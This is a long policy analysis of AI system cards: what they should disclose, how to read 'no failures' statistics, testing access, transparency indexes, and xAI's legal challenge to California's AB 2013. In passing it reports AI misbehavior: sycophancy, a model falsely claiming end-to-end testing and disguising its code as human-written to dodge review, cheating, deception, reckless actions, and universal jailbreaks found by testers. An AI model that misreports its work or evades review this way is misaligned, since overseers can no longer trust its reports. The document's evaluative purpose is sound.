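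One advantage of using the **number of users affected** is that the company knows it before release. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025, so any error in the default model would reach a very large number of people. But the image instruction reached the same audience and harmed nobody. The number of users indicates how much harm a mistake could do, but not whether there is one, and a rule based on it would exempt a dangerous model with few users.

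Behavior is the only one of the four that separates the two harmful updates from the harmless one. Audience size is still useful for deciding how much care an update deserves before its effects are known. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could run the same behavior tests on every version, including prompt changes, and publish a short note each time. The note would identify the version, give the scores that had moved by more than a stated amount, and list the tests the developer had not repeated. A full card would be necessary only if a capability test or a large change in behavior called for one. In the note for April 2025, OpenAI would have had to disclose that it had no test for sycophancy and that some testers had doubts about the model's manner.

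OpenAI already tests each candidate model before release, so the note would mostly report existing results. The company could object that it changes models too often to write one each time, and that objection has some merit for experiments. A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the note unless they can still use both versions. The name "chatgpt-4o-latest" pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using, so it presumably switched back to the older model when OpenAI reversed the update. After that, a researcher who wanted to measure the sycophantic version would have needed OpenAI's help or answers saved during the few days it was public.

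If a launch requires open sign-up, an A/B test is not a launch, because OpenAI picks the users. But unlike the trusted testers of Google's Deep Think, those users may not have volunteered. OpenAI proposed an "alpha" phase in which people would opt in to try a version before its release, but it planned the phase only for "some cases" and did not offer it as a replacement for A/B tests.

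## How little a card can say and still count

An update note or a full card for a new model is useful only if readers can check what it says. A thin card leaves out the information they need to do that, and six items matter most.

| What the card should give | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| The version tested | Whether the results apply to the model people use |
| How hard the testers tried to draw out an ability | Whether the model could not do the task or merely did not |
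| The number of attempts | Whether a clean result means safety or a small sample |
| The threshold | What result would have changed the decision to release |
| Who outside the company tested the model, and on what terms | Whether anyone without a stake in the launch looked |
| The misbehavior seen | What the developer already knows can go wrong |

For severe risks, Google's April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none of this. The original model card template did not call for much of it either. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the template does not prescribe how to link each ability tested to the benchmark, prompts and scoring behind the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a fuller form, in which developers would state whether they had run unreported tests on earlier versions, whether the published results came from a version other than the released one, and what legal or strategic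 limits kept other results private. Biology and chemistry tests have their own reporting standard, STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which *Frontier AI Auditing* cites.

### What "no failures" means

Suppose a card reports that testers asked a model for help with a nerve agent and that it never complied. If the model complies with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it never complies in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, a clean result rules out only the values of *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean result is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is fairly large.

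| Attempts, all without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a million such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | About 139,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |

After 20 attempts with no failures, the model might still comply as often as about one time in seven. After 1,000, the worst case is about one time in 330. A card that reports "no failures" without the number of attempts could mean either.

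Comparisons between models are also hard to judge when a card omits the number of test prompts. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version gave safe answers to 99.5% of jailbreak prompts about nonviolent crime, against 98.5% for o3, but the table does not give the number of prompts. With 200 prompts, the gap would be one failure against three, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it would be 50 against 150, a real improvement. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says which differences it considers statistically significant, which helps, but readers cannot redo the calculation.

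A large test can still miss failures if it uses the wrong queries. Grok 4's 0% failure rate on xAI's several thousand harmful queries would normally suggest a true rate of around 0.1% or less, yet the model still explained how to make sarin. That estimate applies only to requests like those in the test.

In tests of what a model can do, evaluators often count a task as solved if any one of several tries succeeds, so allowing more tries raises the score. A model with a 10% chance of solving a hacking challenge on each independent try would score 10% with one try, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists test methods card by card and shows how much the number of tries varies. OpenAI allowed GPT-5.5 twelve tries at each challenge in one set, Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 4.7 ten in another, and Meta reported results for its Muse Spark model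 at everything from one try to thirty. Meta's approach is the most informative because readers can pick the number of tries that fits the attacker they have in mind.

### How hard the testers tried

*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's full ability during testing. Testers may remove the model's refusals, give it tools such as a web browser, or let it think for longer. The Future of Life Institute found descriptions of all three techniques for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark. It found only a description of removing refusals for xAI's Grok 4.1, and no descriptions of any of the three for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral.

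How much elicitation a card needs depends on what the developer concludes. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts safety claims by type and sets out the evidence each type requires. For example, it treats a claim that a model has crossed a danger threshold separately from a claim that it has not.

Meta ran its most sensitive biology and chemistry tests on Muse Spark in an isolated computing cluster without external tools, and treated the scores as a lower bound on the model's ability. This hardly weakens Meta's conclusion, because the model without safeguards already scored too high for Meta to rule out its "high risk" level, and more effort could only have raised the scores. OpenAI also described its tests of GPT-5.5's ability to speed up AI research as a lower bound, but it concluded that the model was below its High threshold. A lower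 bound supports that conclusion only if the scores are far below the threshold. OpenAI's main evidence that they were was that GPT-5.5 had improved only modestly on GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a reader also has to trust OpenAI's judgment of the earlier model.

The threshold can be a number or someone's judgment. To decide whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of capability gains. It also relied on its responsible scaling officer, who had talked to staff and watched how they used the model, and who judged that it was not close to replacing senior researchers. The institute's reviewers complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds. But a company can set a numerical threshold at a level its model already meets, as xAI apparently did with its limit on lying.

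Readers can learn little about safety from a score without a threshold of any kind. Z.ai presented GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, as an achievement. Readers cannot tell from this whether the company would have considered any score too high.

The most direct evidence on weapons would come from *uplift trials*, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. None of the nine companies in the index reported one for the flagship model it was graded on. Anthropic had run such trials on Opus 4.6 but not on Opus 4.7. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomized trial that gave novices either language models or only the internet and observed their work in a real laboratory. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier Google model. For most flagship models, readers get scores on written questions and simulated tasks, and have to guess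 how well those scores predict what a person could do in a laboratory.

### Who tested it, and on what terms

A list of outside testers is a good sign, but testers often cannot publish freely. OpenAI told the institute that results from before release fall under a nondisclosure agreement or need its approval, and that it has the final say on what goes into its cards. Google DeepMind also has the final say on its cards. Both companies pay testers, though OpenAI reported no financial ties to METR or to the American and British government institutes. Both said the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks.

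None of this is a review of the company's own tests. The institute looked for any mention of independent experts checking a developer's results and its interpretation of them, and found none at the nine companies.

The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show why a system card that reports outside testers' findings is more useful to customers than one that only names or thanks the testers. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, for the model's cybersecurity safeguards "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before the public release in July 2026. METR said the model cheated more than any other public model it had assessed.

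### When the tested model is not the released one

OpenAI's card for o1, a reasoning model released in full in December 2024, is the best-known early case. OpenAI ran its main tests for severe risks on a near-final checkpoint and then trained the model a little further. It disclosed this, described the later changes as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, and judged that the earlier results still applied. That judgment was plausible, but readers had to take it on trust, and better instruction-following can itself raise a model's score on a long task.

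Developers now usually identify the version more clearly. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and that it notes throughout whether it tested the version with or without extra safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's sheets record that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same versions of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark that had gone through the final round of safety-framework tests. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round but described the changes, and it referred readers to a report on the older Gemini 3 Pro for details of its methods.

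The tested model may match the released one in some tests and not in others. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested for misalignment on pre-release checkpoints, and the evaluator Apollo Research limited its conclusion about scheming to the checkpoint it had seen. The surest practice is to give the model version beside each result rather than once at the front of the card.

A change log helps readers notice when a developer changes a model after publishing its card. Anthropic's log for Fable 5 has two dated entries. Some of the June 11 changes were corrections, but one recorded a change to the product. Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that it was limiting the model's effectiveness on requests to help build competing frontier models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Under the revised version, these requests go to an older Opus model. Anthropic rewrote the description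 of the safeguards throughout the card, but kept and labeled the model welfare passages about the first version.

In the June 25 entry, Anthropic corrected the executive summary, which had rated the risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the full chapter. It also admitted that it had described a change to one benchmark's grading that it had not yet made when it ran the published tests. Both mistakes were minor, and the first overstated the risk, but for 16 days anyone who read only the summary had the wrong rating. The log lets readers see what changed and when, whereas they learned of xAI's unannounced edit to the Grok 4 card only because Stein-Perlman noticed it.

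Some cards depend on the assessment of another model. In July, Anthropic based part of its case for Claude Opus 5 on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated very low. This is a legitimate way to write a shorter card, and OpenAI could have done something similar for GPT-4.1, but any error in the older assessment carries over to the new card. Within weeks, Anthropic raised that rating from very low to low, and readers of the Opus 5 card would have to learn this elsewhere.

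### Does length measure adequacy?

Recent cards vary widely in length. In the table, "at least" marks the highest page that the Future of Life Institute cites, so the full document may be longer. The 319-page figure for Fable 5 comes from Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, which describes an archived copy. The card's own table of contents runs to page 316.

| Card | Pages | Conclusion on biological weapons | Outside testers | Misbehavior reported |
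|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 319 | Could help make known weapons; probably not novel ones | METR, UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan, Andon Labs and others | Sometimes reckless or destructive in pursuing a user's goal |
| Muse Spark | At least 70 | "High risk" without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Eight organizations, including Apollo Research and SecureBio | Tests for misaligned tendencies; overall risk moderate or lower |
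| GPT-5.5 | At least 38 | High, but below the top level, Critical | Five, including two government institutes | Slightly more misaligned than earlier models, nothing severe |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least 8, plus at least 15 on Gemini 3 Pro | Below Google's alert threshold | Three, by the institute's list | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro at recognizing its situation, though inconsistently |
| Grok 4.1 | At least 4 | No risk level given | None named | More deception and manipulation than before |

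A card's length has some bearing on its adequacy. Four or five pages leave little room to describe methods, and the shortest card in the table is also the weakest. A developer that reports the number of attempts, the tools and the outside findings for each of several dangers will need dozens of pages.

Page counts also mislead, because much of a long card is not about safety. According to its table of contents, the Fable 5 card devotes about 119 pages to alignment, 56 to ordinary capabilities such as coding and office work, and 34 to the model's welfare. Chemical and biological weapons take up 16 pages, of which the chemistry results fill about one. The 56 pages on capabilities would suit a product brochure. The alignment chapter has a better reason to be long, because it explains how far Anthropic trusts its own tests, including whether the model knew when testers were evaluating it. Some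 of the most useful material is short. One page describes cases in which Claude falsely said it had tested work from end to end, and another describes cases in which it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

Long cards have drawbacks too. Few customers will read 319 pages, so most will rely on the summary, and omissions are harder to notice in a long document. The GPT-6 Astra card is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems, but it leaves out the model's risk tiers, which would have taken a few lines.

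A developer could cover all six items for a single danger in one paragraph. An invented card might read, "We tested the released version, with its refusals removed and a web browser added, on 1,000 attempts to plan a synthesis. It succeeded 12 times. We would have delayed the launch at 50 successes. An outside laboratory, which we paid, repeated the test and counted 15 successes. In internal use, the model twice concealed an error." A reader would learn more about severe risks from a few such paragraphs than from Google's six-page card of April 2025, and perhaps more than from some much longer cards.

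### How the indexes score the companies

Two indexes compare companies' disclosure more systematically, though neither grades individual cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100, using 100 indicators that range from training data and computing to safety tests and effects on society. Seven of the 23 companies the team contacted submitted reports on their own practices. The team gathered the information itself for the other six it scored, including Anthropic. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, perhaps partly because the team made several indicators stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

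The Future of Life Institute relied on expert judgment instead. It collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It also surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The overall grade is the average of the area grades. The table compares the two indexes, using the transparency scores Aigazine lists, except for xAI's, which comes from Wan and colleagues.

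| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Change since 2024 | Overall safety grade, 2026 | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 41 | −6 | C | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | C | C+ | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Not scored before | F | F | D− |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not scored before | D− | F | D |
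| Mistral | 18 | −37 | F | F | D− |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored before | F | D− | D |

Anthropic has the highest score in the table on both indexes, but it earned fewer than half the points for transparency and only a C+ for safety. On the institute's scale, a C in risk assessment means partial assessments with little outside input. On transparency, Anthropic scored on almost every indicator that OpenAI did, and on some others, but IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, all scored far higher, with IBM at 95.

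**Meta**'s transparency score fell by almost half, and it went from first to last among the six companies the team had scored every year since 2023. But Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that this score was for Llama 4. The newer Muse Spark report is far fuller, and the institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. Meta's D+ for risk assessment still looks harsh next to the institute's own evidence, which includes eight outside organizations, tests without refusals, and outside testing completed before Meta put the model into broad internal use. OpenAI got a C+, though it let its staff use GPT-5.5 widely before outside testing was complete. The panel did note that Meta had not tested for harmful manipulation.

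Neither index measures exactly what a reader of a system card needs. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can be open about how it built a model without having addressed the hardest questions about the model's dangers. The transparency team did find that companies test their flagship models extensively but usually give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and where they overlap, a high score may reflect memorized answers. The institute's panel had to assume that companies' reports were truthful.

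Results also depend heavily on what the scorers count. xAI scored 14 in the transparency index for Grok 3, while *AI Transparency Atlas* put it at about 80%, level with Anthropic and Microsoft, based on the documentation for Grok 4.1. Some of the gap comes from the different models and from the Atlas's weights, which assign 45% of the score to safety evaluation and critical risks. But the Atlas's automated pipeline scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. At that price it can probably check whether a card covers a topic, but not whether the evidence would convince an expert. By that measure, the Grok 4.1 card, which gives no risk level and names no outside testers, does about as well as cards many times its length.

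## Reasons of speed, security and trade secrecy

A developer that calls a model "not a frontier model", a release "experimental" or a change "only an update" is relying on how it classifies the product. Other reasons, such as competition, staff time, an earlier card, security, trade secrets and free speech, could apply to any model. For each of these, the questions are whether it justifies silence, delay or only leaving out some details, whether other companies under the same pressure published system cards, and whether the developer would accept the same reason from a competitor.

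### Competition leaves little time

Shortly before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate it, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called the hurry "reckless" and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less.

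The testers were anonymous, and the comparison may exaggerate the change because automated tests take much less time than expert trials. OpenAI still published a system card for o3 on launch day, so competition seems to have shortened the testing without stopping the company from reporting on it. Lack of time is therefore a weak explanation for a missing card, and a card published on time can still be based on hurried tests.

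Some safety frameworks explicitly allow for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to them. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, which would have required the company to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own.

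These clauses cover safeguards, not reports, so a competitor's failure to publish a card would not trigger them. OpenAI would even have to publish more when it relaxed its rules. The clauses also work better if companies publish cards, because a developer can hardly judge whether a rival's safeguards are comparable when the rival has not described them.

A developer chooses its launch date, so it can hold back a model until the card is ready, though it may lose customers if it waits a week while competitors release new models. Anthropic faced the same competitive pressure and published its Fable 5 card on launch day. xAI had started later than its rivals and was trying to catch up when it launched Grok 4 without a card. Barak of OpenAI and Marks of Anthropic, speaking for themselves, did not treat the race as an excuse. Because competition affects every developer, it is a better argument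 for a common deadline than for letting each company set its own.

### Writing takes staff from testing

xAI has complained about the cost of documentation in court. It is suing to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company says it would need "substantial time and resources" to locate, catalogue and summarize the data behind every model it has released, and that the cost rises with the age of the model.

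If old records are hard to reconstruct, the easiest time to write a system card is during testing. Before it can sensibly decide to release a model, a developer needs to know which version it tested, what the scores were and which result would have stopped the launch. Writing those facts on a page or two adds little work.

A long card, by contrast, can take time away from testing, because the few biologists who can run an expert trial may also have to write the chapter about it. That justifies a shorter card, and a developer could start by cutting material unrelated to safety, such as benchmark results for office work. Large developers can clearly manage more. Anthropic published cards for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 only about ten weeks apart. A start-up could reasonably ask for more patience, and its larger competitors might well agree, but they would have less reason to accept the same request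 from each other.

### An earlier card already covers the model

Developers can save staff time by relying on an earlier system card, as OpenAI partly did for GPT-5.2. This is reasonable when the developer has checked that the new model differs little from the old one.

GPT-4.1 is an example of why the check matters. It did worse than GPT-4o on StrongReject, a test of jailbreak resistance. If OpenAI had only referred readers to the GPT-4o card, they would have assumed that the two models resisted jailbreaks about equally well.

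An earlier card therefore justifies publishing only a short addendum that names the older card, lists the tests the developer repeated and reports what changed. The developer still needs to publish the addendum, because without it nobody outside the company knows which card is supposed to apply. Anthropic relied on its assessment of Fable 5 when it released Opus 5, but it still wrote a card for Opus 5. Competitors and customers would have no way to check a bare assurance that "the old card covers it".

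### Details could help attackers

Some safety findings, such as a list of prompts that defeat a model's filters, are information hazards, meaning that publishing them could help someone do harm. In the GPT-4 technical report of 2023, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training computation and data. OpenAI still attached a long system card on the model's risks.

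A developer can usually publish its conclusion about a model's risks without describing the dangerous method. For example, hackers could not have learned any technique from Google's cyber warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They might have learned which model to try, but Google was already advertising the model's abilities.

The case for delay is stronger. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the vendor time to fix it before they publish, and the same practice makes sense for jailbreaks. OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreaks that British government testers found in GPT-5.6 Sol before the public could use the model. But if the developer releases the model before fixing the flaw, withholding the details protects very little. Users discovered how weak Grok 4's safeguards were within days of its release, long before xAI published its card.

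Developers can also show hazardous details to specialists in private. OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints, selected test results and versions with fewer safeguards, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Testers in biology and cybersecurity tried models with and without protections. Private sharing works well for details, but customers still need a public conclusion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all publish conclusions about biological weapons despite the hazard. If a rival said only that its results were too dangerous to describe, these companies could not tell whether it was being careful or had not run the tests.

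### Details could help competitors

xAI has made the fullest argument for trade secrecy in its suit over AB 2013. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" that addresses 12 topics, including the sources and size of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. The deadline resembles the custom for system cards, since developers must post the summary before they release a new system or a substantial update, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains.

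xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and published a limited summary the next day. Its trade-secret argument has several steps:

1. Information about its datasets is valuable because competitors do not have it, and xAI takes care to keep it secret, so it is a trade secret.
2. US law treats trade secrets as property.
3. Publication destroys that property, because its value lies in keeping others out.
4. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and AB 2013 offers none.

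The motion gives an example of the harm. Many developers train on legal documents from court websites, but one that also used less obvious sources might answer legal questions better. Competitors that learned of those sources could collect the same data. xAI also argues that it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and could not have expected to lose their secrecy.

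On March 4, 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He stopped at the first step of his analysis because xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were notably larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI also conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping data. Bernal criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), but accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets.

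Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their training data summaries and did not sue. Both summaries are general, especially OpenAI's. If California accepts them, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would reveal more. Sokhansanj sees one strength in xAI's claim, which is that the law also covers models released before it existed.

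The trade secrecy argument is much weaker for system cards, as xAI's own motion shows. In it, xAI distinguishes a model's inputs, such as training data, from its outputs. The company argues that consumers care how well a model performs and that it publishes model cards "for precisely that reason", citing the Grok 4 Fast card, which reports tests for political bias and for giving in to users' wrong suggestions. Safety scores are results of this kind, and a competitor cannot reconstruct a dataset from them.

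A card might still reveal secrets, such as an unusual training method or the techniques testers used to bring out a model's abilities, but developers can redact these. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from their public safety documents, which Sokhansanj calls a safety valve, whereas xAI complains that AB 2013 has no such mechanism. xAI has also benefited from its competitors' openness by using Anthropic's sycophancy test on Grok 4.

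### Compelled disclosure violates free speech

xAI's second legal argument could affect safety reports more than the first. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak, and courts have applied it to companies and to plain statements of fact. xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to publish specific content. It also accuses the law of favoring some viewpoints, because the law exempts systems for security, aircraft and national defense and because a supporter of the bill hoped it would expose biased data. Sokhansanj considers the argument from the exemptions weak.

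Whether an AI transparency law survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on how strictly a court reviews it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three standards of review. The two that are easier for a law to meet come from the Supreme Court cases *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*.

| Standard | What it takes for the law to survive | Who favors it for AB 2013 |
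|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early evidence |
| Relaxed review (*Zauderer*) | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass | California and its supporters |

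Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help people choose between products. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. He also found nothing in the law or in legislators' statements to support the charge that California wanted to influence what models say. But he left open whether the law demands more than it needs to, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints this part of the ruling.

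The third argument was that the law is too vague. xAI wrote that it could not tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages, and that the law never defines "dataset". Bernal noted that xAI used the word easily throughout its own complaint, and that the 12 topics gave developers guidance. A law that only required an "adequate" system card would be open to the same objection, so legislators would do better to list what a card must contain.

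xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that Bernal had recognized that "consumer curiosity" is not enough to justify such a law and had then ruled against xAI on speculation that California might later find a better reason, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also took the state's side. The institute's page on the case, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), summarizes its argument that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about products.

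The judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and Popular AI notes that the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the constitutional questions may stay open even after a decision.

The Supreme Court may answer some of them first. Bernal relied on a Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an Oregon law on drug prices, and drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. On June 22 the Court asked for the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, reads the request as a sign of interest and cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70% to 75% of such cases.

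A broad victory for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California, told the newsletter that xAI would probably lose but that a win would have severe consequences.

Safety reports may be harder to defend than data summaries. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are more comfortable with laws that require facts about how a product works than with those that make a company call its product harmful. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children, partly because it made businesses give opinions. A system card contains both facts, such as a score on a virology test, and judgments, such as "the risk of catastrophic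 harm is low."

A ruling for xAI would limit what a state can demand, but it would not give a developer a reason to keep its test results private. xAI seems willing to allow its competitors the same freedom. Its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the drug-price case, defends the right of companies in general to stay silent, even about product flaws revealed by their internal analysis. Read literally, that would cover most of a system card. But xAI concedes in a footnote that health and safety warnings may deserve the more relaxed standard, and in the California case it criticized AB 2013 for not requiring developers to warn the public about the dangers of their products.

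## Whether late cards broke the companies' promises

Before the disputed launches of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all told governments that they would report publicly on their models. A good general reason for not reporting does not excuse a company that made such a promise unless the promise itself allows the exception. Three documents are relevant, and the companies did not all accept the same ones.

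### What the companies agreed to

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, listed in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the government's fact sheet. The sixth was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", so that users would understand the systems they use. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI is not among the 16 signatories.

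The September companies signed a different text. The July version covers models more powerful than the whole industry's frontier, while the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The second rule is easier to apply, and it asks more of companies that trail the leaders. Google and OpenAI signed the first. Both versions were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo the commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

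In October 2023, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* called on developers to publish transparency reports on "all new significant releases". There was no formal signing like the one the White House arranged. Inflection AI, for example, declared its support in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, and Nolan and Kahn count Google among the companies that committed to comply. According to IEU Monitoring (2025), 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI but not xAI, pledged in early 2025 to complete an OECD reporting form based on the code. The form covers a company's general practices, so completing it does not produce a report on any particular release.

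Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. In the preamble, the companies affirm existing best practices, including public reporting on what models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for. The eight numbered paragraphs that follow include commitments to assess a model's risks before deploying it (paragraph I), to be open with the public about how the companies carry out the earlier paragraphs (paragraph VII), and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks (paragraph VIII).

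| | White House (July version) | G7 code | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | "The most advanced AI systems" | Those that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models |
| When a report is due | No date | No date, but companies should keep reports current | No date |
| Contents | Safety tests, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, results of adversarial testing | Much the same, offered as examples | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, how the company assesses risks, the role of outsiders |
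| Exceptions | Dangerous-capability results that it would be irresponsible to publish | Companies act "in line with a risk-based approach" | Details that would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |

The only publication deadline in the three documents is for the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, which were due by the AI summit in France in February 2025.

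### The letter to Google DeepMind

On August 29, 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British lawmakers. Volunteers had gathered support by emailing their members of Parliament. The signatories came from at least ten parties, both Houses of Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 names.

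The letter accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety report, had followed it "a month later" with a minimal card (the gap was 22 days), and had refused to tell journalists whether government institutes had tested the model. The signatories rejected Google's defense that the release was experimental, since anyone on the internet could use the model. They asked Google to do three things:

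1. Define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model.
2. Publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
3. State, for every release, which government agencies and outside groups had tested the model, and when.

Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies also appeared to have broken their pledges. His group picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters nearby, in London. The lawmakers also had a domestic reason to act. Peter Kyle, who became technology minister, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would require leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans.

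Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It said its development process included rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Fortune printed the same statement. Most readers would have concluded that the institute tested the model before release. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after March 25. It also named three of its other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, two months after it last revised the Gemini 2.5 Pro card in June.

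Governments had complained about late access before. At the 2023 summit in Bletchley Park, England, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models.

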